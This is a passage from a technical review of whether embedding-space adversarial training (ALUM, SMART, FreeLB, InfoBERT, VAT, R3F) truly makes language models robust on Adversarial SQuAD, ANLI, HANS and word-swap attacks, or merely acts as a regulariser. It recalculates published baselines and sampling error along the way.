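Liu and colleagues report that ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy on ANLI by 7.3 points. They also report gains on Adversarial SQuAD, where a distracting sentence follows the paragraph that contains the answer. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer in the paragraph is John Elway, but the added sentence mentions a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A leading system from 2017 answered correctly without the added sentence but chose Jeff Dean with it. Jia and Liang tested sixteen systems of that time, and adding such sentences with their AddSent method cut the average score from 75 to 36.

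Those scores are F1, which gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares words with the correct one. The other usual score, exact match, gives no partial credit, so it can never be higher than F1. The ALUM paper's table puts exact match first and F1 second. That order fits the BERT rows, but in the RoBERTa rows the first number is larger, so those scores must be swapped. Wang and colleagues list the same ALUM result on AddSent with 75.5 as F1 and 69.4 as exact match. The 3.4-point F1 gain that Liu and colleagues report for RoBERTa on AddSent is therefore the gain in exact match, and the F1 gain is 3.2 points. The table below gives F1 throughout.

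| Model | Training | Source | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | standard | Liu and colleagues | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| BERT-base | standard, longer pretraining (BERT+) | Liu and colleagues | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| BERT-base | ALUM | Liu and colleagues | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | standard | Liu and colleagues | – | 72.3 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | ALUM | Liu and colleagues | – | 75.5 | 81.4 |
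| RoBERTa-large | standard | Wang and colleagues | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | FreeLB | Wang and colleagues | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT without FreeLB | Wang and colleagues | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | InfoBERT with FreeLB | Wang and colleagues | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

Most of ALUM's gain over standard BERT remains when the comparison is with BERT+, the equal-time control. On AddSent, ALUM scores 6.4 points higher than standard BERT and 4.2 points higher than BERT+. On AddOneSent, it scores 5.0 and 4.1 points higher, respectively. Longer pretraining therefore accounts for about a third of the gain on AddSent and less than a fifth of the gain on AddOneSent.

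It is less clear that the remaining gain is robustness. ALUM also beats BERT+ on ordinary SQuAD, by 1.2 points. That gain is smaller, but BERT+ is only 10.4 points short of a perfect score there, so ALUM closes about 12% of the shortfall. It closes about 10% on AddSent and 12% on AddOneSent. The gap between ordinary and adversarial scores narrows in points, as Liu and colleagues say, but ALUM removes about the same proportion of errors with or without the distracting sentence. A model that was simply better at reading comprehension would be expected to do the same.

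The RoBERTa results fit the robustness case better. FreeLB closes only about 5% of the shortfall on ordinary SQuAD, but 13% on AddSent and 9% on AddOneSent. InfoBERT without FreeLB gains nothing on ordinary SQuAD and closes about a fifth of the shortfall on both adversarial versions. These models cannot have learned the distractors' pattern during fine-tuning, because Wang and colleagues used only ordinary SQuAD. Jia and Liang showed that learning this pattern can inflate scores. When they trained a model on their own distracting sentences, its AddSent score rose from 35 to 70, but the model scored only 39 when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used new fake answers.

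None of the RoBERTa results on this test has a control trained for the same amount of time. This may not matter much for ALUM, since extra pretraining without the penalty did not help RoBERTa on MNLI or on film reviews. For FreeLB, nobody in these comparisons fine-tuned the standard model for longer. The test also uses a sample of only 1,000 questions, so chance could easily account for a one-point difference. Wang and colleagues report one score per method, with no measure of spread.

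### The best score came without adversarial training

InfoBERT without FreeLB has the highest scores in the table and never trains on perturbed embeddings, so a gain of this size does not require such training. With FreeLB added, InfoBERT scored 0.5 and 1.0 points lower. Those drops could be chance, but FreeLB on its own had gained 3.4 points on AddSent, and adding it to InfoBERT brought no gain. The two methods may correct the same weakness, or both may be general aids to fine-tuning whose effects overlap. InfoBERT does use the embedding gradient to choose which words to emphasise, so the gradient may be useful even if training on the perturbed input is not.

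The result also goes against a prediction that Wang and colleagues drew from their theory. They proved a bound of the form

|I(Y; T) − I(Y; T′)| ≤ B₀ + terms that grow with I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) and I(X′ᵢ; T′ᵢ)

where Y is the label, Xᵢ is a word, T is the set of word features that the model computes, I is mutual information, and the primes mark the attacked sentence. The left side is the loss of useful information under attack. InfoBERT's first term reduces I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ), and Wang and colleagues expected adversarial training to reduce the matching quantity for attacked sentences and so make the model more robust still. On Adversarial SQuAD this did not happen. The theorem allows for that, because B₀ stays in the bound whatever happens to the other terms, and lowering an upper limit need not lower the quantity beneath it. Besides, for question answering they gave this first term a thousandth of the weight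 it had for RoBERTa on NLI, so it probably contributed little to InfoBERT's best scores.

Wang and colleagues may have used the adversarial test results to choose that weight, since they plot adversarial F1 for each value they tried. But the value they chose also gave the best ordinary F1, so they would have picked it without those results.

A more recent comparison also found no advantage in perturbing embeddings. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for a shared task on logical reasoning. Its developers tried FreeLB to protect the system against grammatical noise and irrelevant premises. The base-size model scored 57.53 with FreeLB and the same with a penalty on inconsistent predictions, which needs less computing time. They dropped FreeLB for the large model to save computing time. This is one score on one task, but the aim was close to that of Adversarial SQuAD.

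The smoothness argument also doesn't match what Adversarial SQuAD measures. Jia and Liang distinguish oversensitivity, in which a model changes its answer because of a change that doesn't matter, from overstability, in which it doesn't respond to a change that does. They built their test for overstability, where models accept a sentence about the wrong person or game because it shares words with the question. When a model failed on AddSent, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The smoothness penalty instead targets oversensitivity. FreeLB and ALUM do improve the scores, but the improvement doesn't follow from the smoothness argument.

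### Synonym swaps

Synonym swaps are closer to the weakness that the argument describes. Wang and colleagues used TextFooler to attack standard BERT-large on 1,000 SNLI test items, then used the altered sentences as a fixed test. Standard BERT scored 0%, and BERT trained with FreeLB scored 46.6%. Much of that gap arises because TextFooler chose the swaps to defeat standard BERT. RoBERTa-large scored 56.6% on the same sentences without any adversarial training.

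A fairer comparison tests each model on word swaps that TextFooler chose against the other model. In that test, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score from 56.6% to 60.4% and BERT's from 44.9% to 50.5%. These gains are useful evidence that the training helps with small changes of wording, but they probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker, who would search for new swaps against the FreeLB model itself.

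### HellaSwag

On HellaSwag's development set, BERT-base scored 39.5%, BERT+ 40.3% and ALUM 44.0%, where guessing would give 25%. BERT+, the equal-time control, thus accounts for only 0.8 points of ALUM's 4.5-point gain. The gains for RoBERTa-large are much smaller and have no equal-time control. ALUM raised the development score from 85.0% to 86.2%, and adding SMART in fine-tuning raised it to 86.9%. ALUM gained 0.4 points on the test set, from 85.2% to 85.6%, which is about the size of the sampling error for a test of 10,000 questions.

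Liu and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of robustness. But its wrong endings came from a language model, not from people trying to fool one, so a higher score may mean only that a model is better at spotting machine-written text from the time the test was made.

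## The case that it is only a better way to fine-tune

The rival view is that the perturbation is a regulariser, an addition to training that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A model that overfits less will do better on new examples of every kind, including hard ones, so a higher score on ANLI or Adversarial SQuAD need not mean that the model has learned to withstand attacks. This view is as old as the methods. *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) proposes worst-case perturbations of a language model's output embeddings to reduce overfitting, and Jiang and colleagues gave a similar reason for SMART.

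The main testable prediction of the regulariser view is that random noise, or a regulariser that leaves the embeddings unchanged, should help about as much as worst-case perturbations. Gains should also be largest where labelled data are scarce, because overfitting is worst there. Finally, two models with the same in-distribution accuracy should do about equally well on adversarial and out-of-distribution tests, however they were trained.

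### SMART without its adversarial term

SMART combines a penalty on perturbed embeddings with a proximal term, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of its earlier versions and perturbs nothing. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with both parts and with each part alone.

| Fine-tuning of BERT-base | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
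| SMART, both parts | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

The scores are accuracies, except in the MRPC column, which matches the F1 scores in the paper's main results. On RTE, a small NLI dataset with about 2,500 training examples, the proximal term alone brings 7.3 of the 7.7 points that the full method gains, and it does so without an adversary. The development set has only 277 items, so the remaining 0.4 points is a single item. Two quite different ways of restraining fine-tuning therefore had the same effect, as the regulariser view predicts.

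The result is different on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples. The full method gains 1.1 points there, while the adversarial penalty alone gains 0.9 and the proximal term alone gains 0.3. The penalty seems to do something on MNLI that the proximal term does not, and overfitting should matter least on a dataset this large. However, the ablation has no run with random noise, so random perturbations might give the same benefit. It also gives only one score per version, and the two partial versions differ by only about 60 correct answers on roughly 9,800 development items.

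The gain from SMART depends less consistently on the amount of training data than the regulariser view suggests. Jiang and colleagues compared MT-DNN, a BERT model already trained on several tasks at once, with and without SMART on different shares of SNLI. SMART's advantage was 0.6 points with 549 training examples, 0.8 with 5,493, 0.3 with 54,936 and 0.1 with the full set. On SciTail, an NLI dataset drawn from science questions, the advantage stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 points for training sets of 23 to 23,596 examples.

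SMART also helped RoBERTa most on the MNLI items on which the five annotators disagreed, and it brought the model's probabilities closer to the split in the annotators' labels. Jiang and colleagues call this robustness to ambiguity, but a regulariser that made the model less overconfident would have the same effects.

If smoothness makes these models more accurate, the smoother of two models should usually score higher. Zhu and colleagues measured smoothness by how far a long search could raise the loss near examples that all their models classified correctly. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the standard multi-step method left RoBERTa with a typical worst-case rise 21 times that of standard fine-tuning, yet it scored higher, at 70.8 against 69.9. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, this method and FreeLB both made the model smoother than standard fine-tuning did, but both scored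 lower, at 91.2 against 91.7. FreeLB was the smoothest on every task and scored best on CoLA and RTE, so there may be some connection, but a gain in accuracy is poor evidence of smoothness.

### Why noise is a weaker penalty

Testing the main prediction requires comparing random noise with the worst-case direction in the same experiment. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*. The team included Liu and Pereira, who led the work on two worst-case methods, ALUM and TAT respectively.

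Their theory helps to explain how the two penalties differ. For a small perturbation δ, the gap between the clean and perturbed predictions is approximately

gap ≈ (k/2) · δᵀAδ, with A = Jᵀ diag(1/f) J

where J holds the slope of each label's probability with respect to each number in the input, f is the vector of probabilities, and k is a constant that depends on how one measures the gap. The factor 1/f makes a given change count for more on a label that the model thinks unlikely.

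Suppose every δ has length r. In the worst direction, the gap is (k/2)r²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. Under random noise, the gap averages (k/2)r² times the sum of A's eigenvalues, divided by the number of coordinates n. NLI has three labels whose probabilities add up to one, so A has at most two positive eigenvalues, and their sum is at most 2λ. The average gap under noise is therefore at most 2/n of the worst-case gap. An input of 30 word pieces with 768 numbers each has 23,040 coordinates, so its worst-case gap is at least 11,520 times its average gap under noise.

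Cheng and colleagues tried the same three penalty weights, 1, 4 and 10, for both noise and the worst-case direction. If the search for the worst direction worked, the penalty for noise was far weaker throughout, and none of these weights could have made up the difference. The experiment is a fair test of the two methods as people use them, but it doesn't show whether noise would match the worst-case direction if its penalty were equally strong.

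It is surprising that noise has any effect when the penalty is so weak. Dropout may be part of the reason. Unless the code prevents it, the clean and noisy passes drop different units, so their predictions would differ even without noise. The penalty then trains the model to make similar predictions whichever units are dropped. VAT would get the same benefit, so any difference between VAT and noise should still come from the choice of direction.

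### Random noise against VAT

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on the original SQuAD, SQuAD 2.0 (which adds unanswerable questions), MNLI and SST-2 (sentences from professional film reviews). They then tested the models on other datasets without further training: the original SQuAD models on Adversarial SQuAD, the MNLI models on HANS, the SQuAD 2.0 models on BioASQ (questions about biomedical articles), and the SST-2 models on IMDB, whose reviews are longer and written by ordinary viewers. They chose all settings using only in-distribution scores.

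For every word piece, they drew a random vector and scaled it to a length of 0.001. This is about four times ALUM's maximum for a word in BERT-base, but hundreds of times smaller than the distance between neighbouring words. Random perturbation training used this vector unchanged, while VAT started from it to search for the most harmful direction. Each method had three versions, which measured the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL), squared Hellinger or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the other two, KL can change when the two predictions are swapped. A further method, Jacobian regularisation, penalises the squares of all the slopes in J directly, with no perturbation and no 1/f weighting.

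The table gives F1 for the question-answering tests and accuracy for the rest.

| Training | SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | AddSent | AddOneSent | HANS | BioASQ | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 88.5 | 76.5 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 87.7 |
| Jacobian | 88.5 | 74.2 | 84.5 | 92.0 | 55.5 | 65.3 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 87.4 |
| Noise, KL | 89.3 | 77.6 | 84.8 | 93.0 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 88.7 |
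| Noise, Hellinger | 89.7 | 77.6 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 88.7 |
| Noise, Jensen–Shannon | 89.8 | 77.5 | 85.4 | 93.5 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 88.3 |
| VAT, KL | 89.9 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 93.1 | 60.6 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 86.7 |
| VAT, Hellinger | 90.2 | 79.2 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 87.4 |
| VAT, Jensen–Shannon | 90.2 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 58.5 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 88.3 |
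| BERT-large, standard | 90.9 | 81.8 | 86.3 | 93.5 | 59.3 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 88.3 |

On in-distribution data, noise gives much of the gain that VAT does. Averaged over the three divergences, noise adds 0.6 points on MNLI and VAT adds 1.0. The gains are 0.9 and 1.0 on SST-2, and 1.1 and 1.6 on the original SQuAD. SQuAD 2.0 is the only dataset where noise gives less than half of VAT's gain, with 1.1 points against 2.6.

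VAT's lead over noise is wider on most of the adversarial tests. It gains an average of 6.8 points on HANS, compared with 2.1 for noise, and 5.7 on AddSent, compared with 2.3. The gains are closer on AddOneSent, at 3.8 and 2.7.

Noise with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and VAT with KL score almost the same in distribution, at 85.4% and 85.3% on MNLI and 89.8 and 89.9 on SQuAD. But the VAT model scores 6.2 points higher on HANS and 4.6 points higher on AddSent. General improvement can't easily explain these gaps, and the regulariser view predicts no such difference. VAT with KL also roughly equals BERT-large on HANS and slightly exceeds it on Adversarial SQuAD, although BERT-large is a point better on both MNLI and SQuAD.

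The results for Jacobian regularisation also fit poorly with the regulariser view. It leaves MNLI accuracy unchanged and lowers the SQuAD 2.0 score by 2.3 points, but it raises the HANS score by 4.2 points, more than any version with noise. A method can apparently help on a hard test without making the model better in general.

The results under domain shift are much less favourable to the worst-case direction. VAT is ahead on BioASQ, with an average gain of 3.8 points against 2.1, but Jacobian regularisation gains 3.7. On IMDB, all three versions with noise do better than standard fine-tuning, while two of the three VAT versions do worse. Random noise doesn't depend on the domain, but Cheng and colleagues suggest that the most harmful direction does, so searching for it on short professional reviews may prepare a model poorly for long amateur ones.

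VAT's lead on HANS is also fragile. In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues hid half of the labels, leaving nearly 200,000 labelled MNLI examples. The penalty methods used the unlabelled half only to compare clean and perturbed predictions. VAT with KL fell from 67.7% to 54.3% on HANS, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while its MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. The average HANS score was 52.9% for VAT and 53.0% for noise. If training on worst-case perturbations had taught the model not to rely on overlapping words, VAT would probably have kept some of its advantage over noise.

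Cheng and colleagues report each result as a single score with no measure of spread. For HANS, they give only overall accuracy, which doesn't separate the entailment items from those where the shortcuts fail. The study is still the best direct evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters, but its tests use distracting sentences and templates, and none uses examples that people wrote to fool a model.

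### R3F, a cheaper method with noise

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, built a method on the idea that the adversary is unnecessary. Their R3F takes SMART's penalty and replaces the search with a random vector z:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · [KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + z)) + KL(f(x + z) ‖ f(x))]

R3F draws each coordinate of its noise vector z from a normal or uniform distribution centred on zero, so it is a kind of random perturbation training. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a standard update takes as much as three forward passes, an R3F update four, and a SMART or FreeLB update at least six.

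They compared the methods on RoBERTa-large with ten random seeds each. They also ran a stronger version of standard fine-tuning, which trained longer and corrected a known flaw in the optimiser. The table gives median scores on the GLUE development sets. The FreeLB row comes from Zhu and colleagues' own five runs.

| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | MNLI | QQP | RTE | QNLI | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
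| Standard, improved | 90.8 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 68.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 92.6 | 88.1 | 95.0 | 91.4 | 71.1 | 96.8 |
| SMART | 90.85 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.9 | 69.4 | 96.6 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 96.2 |

R3F has a higher median than SMART on five of the seven tasks. SMART is ahead on RTE and SST-2, and its best published RTE score, 92.0, is well above R3F's best of 88.5. SMART's median on MRPC is oddly low, below the 84.4 that Aghajanyan and colleagues got from ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported 89.2 with SMART. Several of the ten SMART runs may have failed, or the reimplementation may not have suited that task. R3F leads on four of the other six tasks, mostly by small margins.

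*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) uses R3F as a baseline instead of FreeLB or SMART, on the grounds that R3F outperformed both. That claim is too strong for FreeLB, because the original comparison set R3F's best of ten runs against FreeLB's published medians. When medians are compared for both, R3F is ahead on three tasks and FreeLB on four.

R3F has no adversary, so rough parity with adversarial training is still enough to support the regulariser view. The improved standard fine-tuning is also an important comparison, because the FreeLB results on Adversarial SQuAD had no such control. On MNLI and SST-2, longer and better-tuned ordinary training did slightly better than FreeLB. On QNLI, MRPC and CoLA, it scored more than two points below FreeLB, so training time alone doesn't explain all of FreeLB's effect.

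Aghajanyan and colleagues also suggest how a regulariser could help on unfamiliar data. They argue that standard fine-tuning causes "representational collapse", damaging general features the model learned in pretraining. To measure this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained only a new output layer for each of six other tasks. The features were least useful after standard fine-tuning, better after SMART, and best on every task after R3F or a close variant. If those features help with unusual sentences, preserving them could raise scores on hard tests without any training against attacks. They did not test R3F on ANLI or HANS, though. On ordinary GLUE tasks, they found that noise can match the worst-case direction, and Cheng and colleagues also found the two fairly close.

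### Attacks on the trained models

If the training only improves fine-tuning, it should raise accuracy and leave the model about as easy to attack as before. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues tested both with BERT in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022). They trained it to classify film reviews from IMDB or from MR, a smaller collection, and measured accuracy on the same source and on Yelp reviews. They then attacked the models with TextFooler, BAE, PSO and A2T, four programs that swap words.

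They tried two kinds of embedding-space training, each with three search steps and a maximum perturbation length of 0.003. One adds the loss on the correct label under perturbation, as in the min-max objective. The other adds the gap between clean and perturbed predictions, as in VAT. For comparison, they trained models on word swaps produced by A2T or another attack program, BERT-Attack. They also trained one on back-translated reviews, which were machine-translated into another language and back with no adversary involved. The table's attack columns show the average success rate of the four attacks, so lower is better.

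| Training | MR accuracy | Yelp, after MR | Attack success, MR | IMDB accuracy | Yelp, after IMDB | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.3 | 87.1 | 62.0 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 63.8 |
| Embeddings, correct label | 86.6 | 88.2 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 66.2 |
| Embeddings, prediction gap | 86.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 71.4 |
| Word swaps, A2T | 83.6 | 83.6 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
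| Word swaps, BERT-Attack | 84.6 | 80.4 | 56.1 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 52.6 |
| Back-translation | 85.0 | 87.8 | 56.5 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 41.6 |

Training on perturbed embeddings with the correct label raised accuracy on both sources and on Yelp. It did almost nothing to protect the MR model, and it made the IMDB model slightly easier to attack. Training on word swaps improved protection but lowered accuracy. Back-translation lowered accuracy very little and gave by far the best protection on IMDB. These results mostly fit the regulariser view. The exception is the VAT-like penalty, which raised accuracy on MR but lowered the same model's accuracy on Yelp by 5.3 points.

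The average combines opposite results for A2T and TextFooler. A2T chooses which word to replace by finding the largest gradient with respect to the embeddings, and both kinds of embedding-space training made it less successful. On MR, its success rate fell from 33.8% to between 21% and 22%. TextFooler deletes words to see which matter most, and its success rate rose from 82.1% to about 88% on MR and from 80.6% to more than 91% on IMDB. Embedding-space training flattens the gradient that A2T follows, so it may have made weak points harder for A2T to find without removing them.

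These figures also qualify the gains Wang and colleagues reported for FreeLB on synonym swaps, because the protection largely disappears when the attacker can target the trained model itself, as in this study.

Advocates of embedding-space training can reasonably reply that a perturbation of length 0.003 is at least fifty times smaller than the limits Zhu and colleagues used for most GLUE tasks. Altinisik and colleagues also cite a benchmark of defences, *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), in which FreeLB did better with no limit on the perturbation. The finding may therefore apply more to SMART and ALUM, whose perturbations are smaller still, than to FreeLB.

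### Larger models and newer tasks

*NEFTune* (2023) later added random noise to the embeddings of larger models, with about 7 billion parameters, while fine-tuning them to follow instructions. It found that the noise improved the models. The method takes its rule for scaling the noise from FreeLB, and is in effect FreeLB's first pass without the adversarial search that follows.

In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, FreeLB tied with a penalty that takes less compute, but this supports the regulariser view less than it first seems to. The task was to judge whether syllogisms are valid and to pick out the relevant premises. The penalty made the model give similar answers to a simple syllogism and a more complicated rewording of it. The FreeLB version already included another form of this penalty, and the model with that form scored 45.03 without FreeLB and 57.53 with it. Adding FreeLB therefore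 helped as much as switching to the other form of the penalty.

These scores come from very few test items. The accuracies are consistent with a test of 190 syllogisms on which each of the tied systems misjudged the validity of one, the version without FreeLB misjudged four, and the plain baseline misjudged two. The ranking formula penalises any sign of bias towards believable conclusions so heavily that a few answers can move the score by more than ten points. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the two methods do the same thing, though it is a good reason to choose the one that needs less compute.

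*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), the newest reply from the other side, argues that gradient-based perturbations have theoretical advantages over random noise. Its experiments use small training sets and noisy text, conditions in which a regulariser should help anyway. But adversarial training helped much more with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of weights, than with fine-tuning of the whole model. This is harder to attribute to reduced overfitting, because a model with few adjustable weights is already less able to overfit, so a pure regulariser should have helped it less.

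## How large the gain on Adversarial NLI is

The most direct claim that embedding-space adversarial training helps against human adversaries rests on two ANLI results. Liu and colleagues report that ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy by 7.3 points, and Jiang and colleagues report that SMART raised it by 7.4. Both teams fine-tuned on ANLI's own training data together with SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, the same mixture that Nie and colleagues used when they introduced the test. Both teams copied the standard RoBERTa's score from Nie and colleagues' paper instead of fine-tuning the model themselves, and they used the wrong score for these two claims.

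### The baseline behind the 7.3 points

Nie and colleagues give two overall scores for each model, one on the whole test set of 3,200 items and one on the exclusive-annotator subset, written by people who wrote none of the training data. RoBERTa-large trained on the full mixture scored 53.7 on the whole test set and 49.7 on the subset. ALUM scored 57.0 on the whole test set and SMART scored 57.1. The published gains of 7.3 and 7.4 points compare these whole-set scores with RoBERTa-large's subset score. Compared with its whole-set score, the gains are 3.3 and 3.4 points.

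The mix-up appears in Liu and colleagues' results table, which lists the full-test scores from the ANLI paper under the development set and the exclusive-annotator scores under the test set. It also inflates ALUM's lead over XLNet, another pretrained model of the time. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 5.0 points, but on the whole test set it is 1.9 points.

Jiang and colleagues correctly list 53.7 under the test set in their table, but in their text they claim a gain of 7.4 points on the test set and 3.4 on the development set. Nie and colleagues report no RoBERTa total for the development set.

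Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the ALUM model with SMART and report a gain of 5.1 points over RoBERTa on the development set. This figure compares the new model's development score of about 58.8 with RoBERTa's test score of 53.7. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a standard RoBERTa that scored 55.5 on the development set, which would make the gain 3.3 points.

The exclusive-annotator subset is harder than the rest of the test for models trained on ANLI. RoBERTa scores 4.0 points lower on it than its published full-test score, and BERT-large scores 5.1 points lower. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but a RoBERTa trained without ANLI data scored about the same on the subset and the full test, so the ANLI-trained models may well have learned some habits of the writers whose examples they trained on. The subset would therefore be a better test of robustness to new writers.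 Neither the ALUM paper nor the SMART paper reports its model's score on the subset.

### A total that doesn't match its parts

The score of 53.7 has a problem too. Nie and colleagues report that the same RoBERTa scored 73.8 on round 1, 48.9 on round 2 and 44.4 on round 3. Weighted by the number of test items in each round, these scores average

(1,000 × 73.8 + 1,000 × 48.9 + 1,200 × 44.4) / 3,200 = 55.0

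The printed total is 1.3 points lower than this, and rounding could account for at most 0.1. The same calculation reproduces the printed total in the table's other ten rows, including those for BERT-large (49.3) and XLNet (55.1) trained on the same data. Later papers used the inconsistent row as their baseline.

If the round scores are right, ALUM's gain is 2.0 points and SMART's is 2.1. If the total is right, at least one round score is too high. An error in one round alone would be about 4 points in round 1 or 2, or about 3.5 in round 3. The 55.0 figure is a recalculation, not a correction by Nie and colleagues, and it is unknown which of their printed figures is wrong.

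Later material from the same project supports the round scores. All three appear again in Nie and colleagues' 2020 conference slides and in the leaderboard in a copy of the project's code repository, which has a note from January 2021. Neither source gives an overall score or mentions an error. The repository also offers a RoBERTa-large that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on the same four datasets, with test scores of 73.6, 49.3 and 45.5. These average 55.5, and each is within about a point of the original round score. If an original round score were wrong by 4 points, a rerun would be unlikely to match it so closely.

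| Baseline for standard RoBERTa-large | Score | ALUM's gain | SMART's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-annotator subset | 49.7 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Whole test set, as printed | 53.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Whole test set, recalculated from the rounds | 55.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Whole test set, rerun model in the repository | 55.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Even the last two rows may not isolate the effect of the perturbations, because the fine-tuning recipes could differ. The repository describes repeating the ANLI items during training as an important detail, because the much larger SNLI and MNLI would otherwise dominate. Liu and colleagues say they followed the original setting, while Jiang and colleagues only list the datasets. Liu and colleagues also trained for up to ten epochs (passes through the data) and kept whichever version did best on the development set. Comparison with a standard RoBERTa trained in exactly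 the same way would isolate the effect, but neither paper includes one.

### Sampling error

A test of 3,200 items only estimates a model's accuracy on items of this kind, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. At 55% accuracy, the standard error is 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is √2 times as large, or about 1.2 points, if their scores are treated as independent.

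The claimed gain of 7.3 points would be almost six standard errors, far too large to be chance. A gain of 3.3 points is 2.7 standard errors, still above the usual threshold of about two. A gain of 2.0 points is only 1.6 standard errors, which could plausibly come from the choice of test items.

This calculation overstates the standard error because both models were tested on the same items, many of which are easy or hard for both. Only the items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between their scores. If those make up a share d of the test, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n). With d at 20%, this is 0.8 points, and a gain of 2.0 points is 2.5 standard errors. With d at 30%, it is 1.0 point. Neither paper reports d, so the evidence for a two-point gain could be fairly good or rather weak.

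Scores also vary by chance because fine-tuning the same model with a different random seed gives a different result. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports spreads of 0.1 to 1.1 points on individual ANLI rounds across five fine-tuning runs of each model. The ALUM and SMART papers give one ANLI score per model and no spread.

### Gains by round

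The gains differ sharply between rounds, which the overall figures do not show. The table gives test accuracy for RoBERTa-large models, all trained on the same four datasets. For the original standard model, the last column gives the recalculated total.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Standard, rerun | 73.6 | 49.3 | 45.5 | 55.5 |
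| FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 73.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 75.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 58.3 |

ALUM and SMART score 1.5 and 1.4 points lower than standard fine-tuning on round 1, but 4.0 and 5.9 points higher on round 3. The standard error of a difference on a single round is 2.0 to 2.2 points by the unpaired method, so the losses on round 1 could easily be chance, while SMART's gain on round 3 is less likely to be.

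Both gains on round 3 use the same baseline, so they are not independent evidence. If that model happened to do badly on round 3, both methods would look better than they are. Against the rerun model, the gains shrink to 2.9 and 4.8 points.

Round 3 is also where standard RoBERTa has learned least from the premises. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on only the hypotheses from the same four datasets, and it scored 49.7 on round 1, 46.3 on round 2 and 42.8 on round 3, all well above chance. Standard RoBERTa, which also sees the premises, scored 24 points higher on round 1, but only 2.6 points higher on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3.

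By that standard, the improvement on round 3 is substantial. ALUM beats the hypothesis-only model by 5.6 points, and SMART beats it by 7.5. They may be making better use of the premise, but they may also be better at exploiting patterns in how the writers phrased their hypotheses, which would raise the score without making the model harder to fool. Hypothesis-only versions of ALUM and SMART would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper includes one.

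### SMART with ANLI data alone

The largest like-for-like gain came when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on the ANLI training data alone, about 163,000 items instead of more than a million. SMART scored 56.9 on the test set, against 51.9 for the standard RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues had trained on the same data, a gain of 5.0 points, or about four standard errors. The SMART paper reports a gain of 5.2, again by subtracting a test score from a development score. In this comparison, the baseline's overall score is consistent with its scores on the individual rounds.

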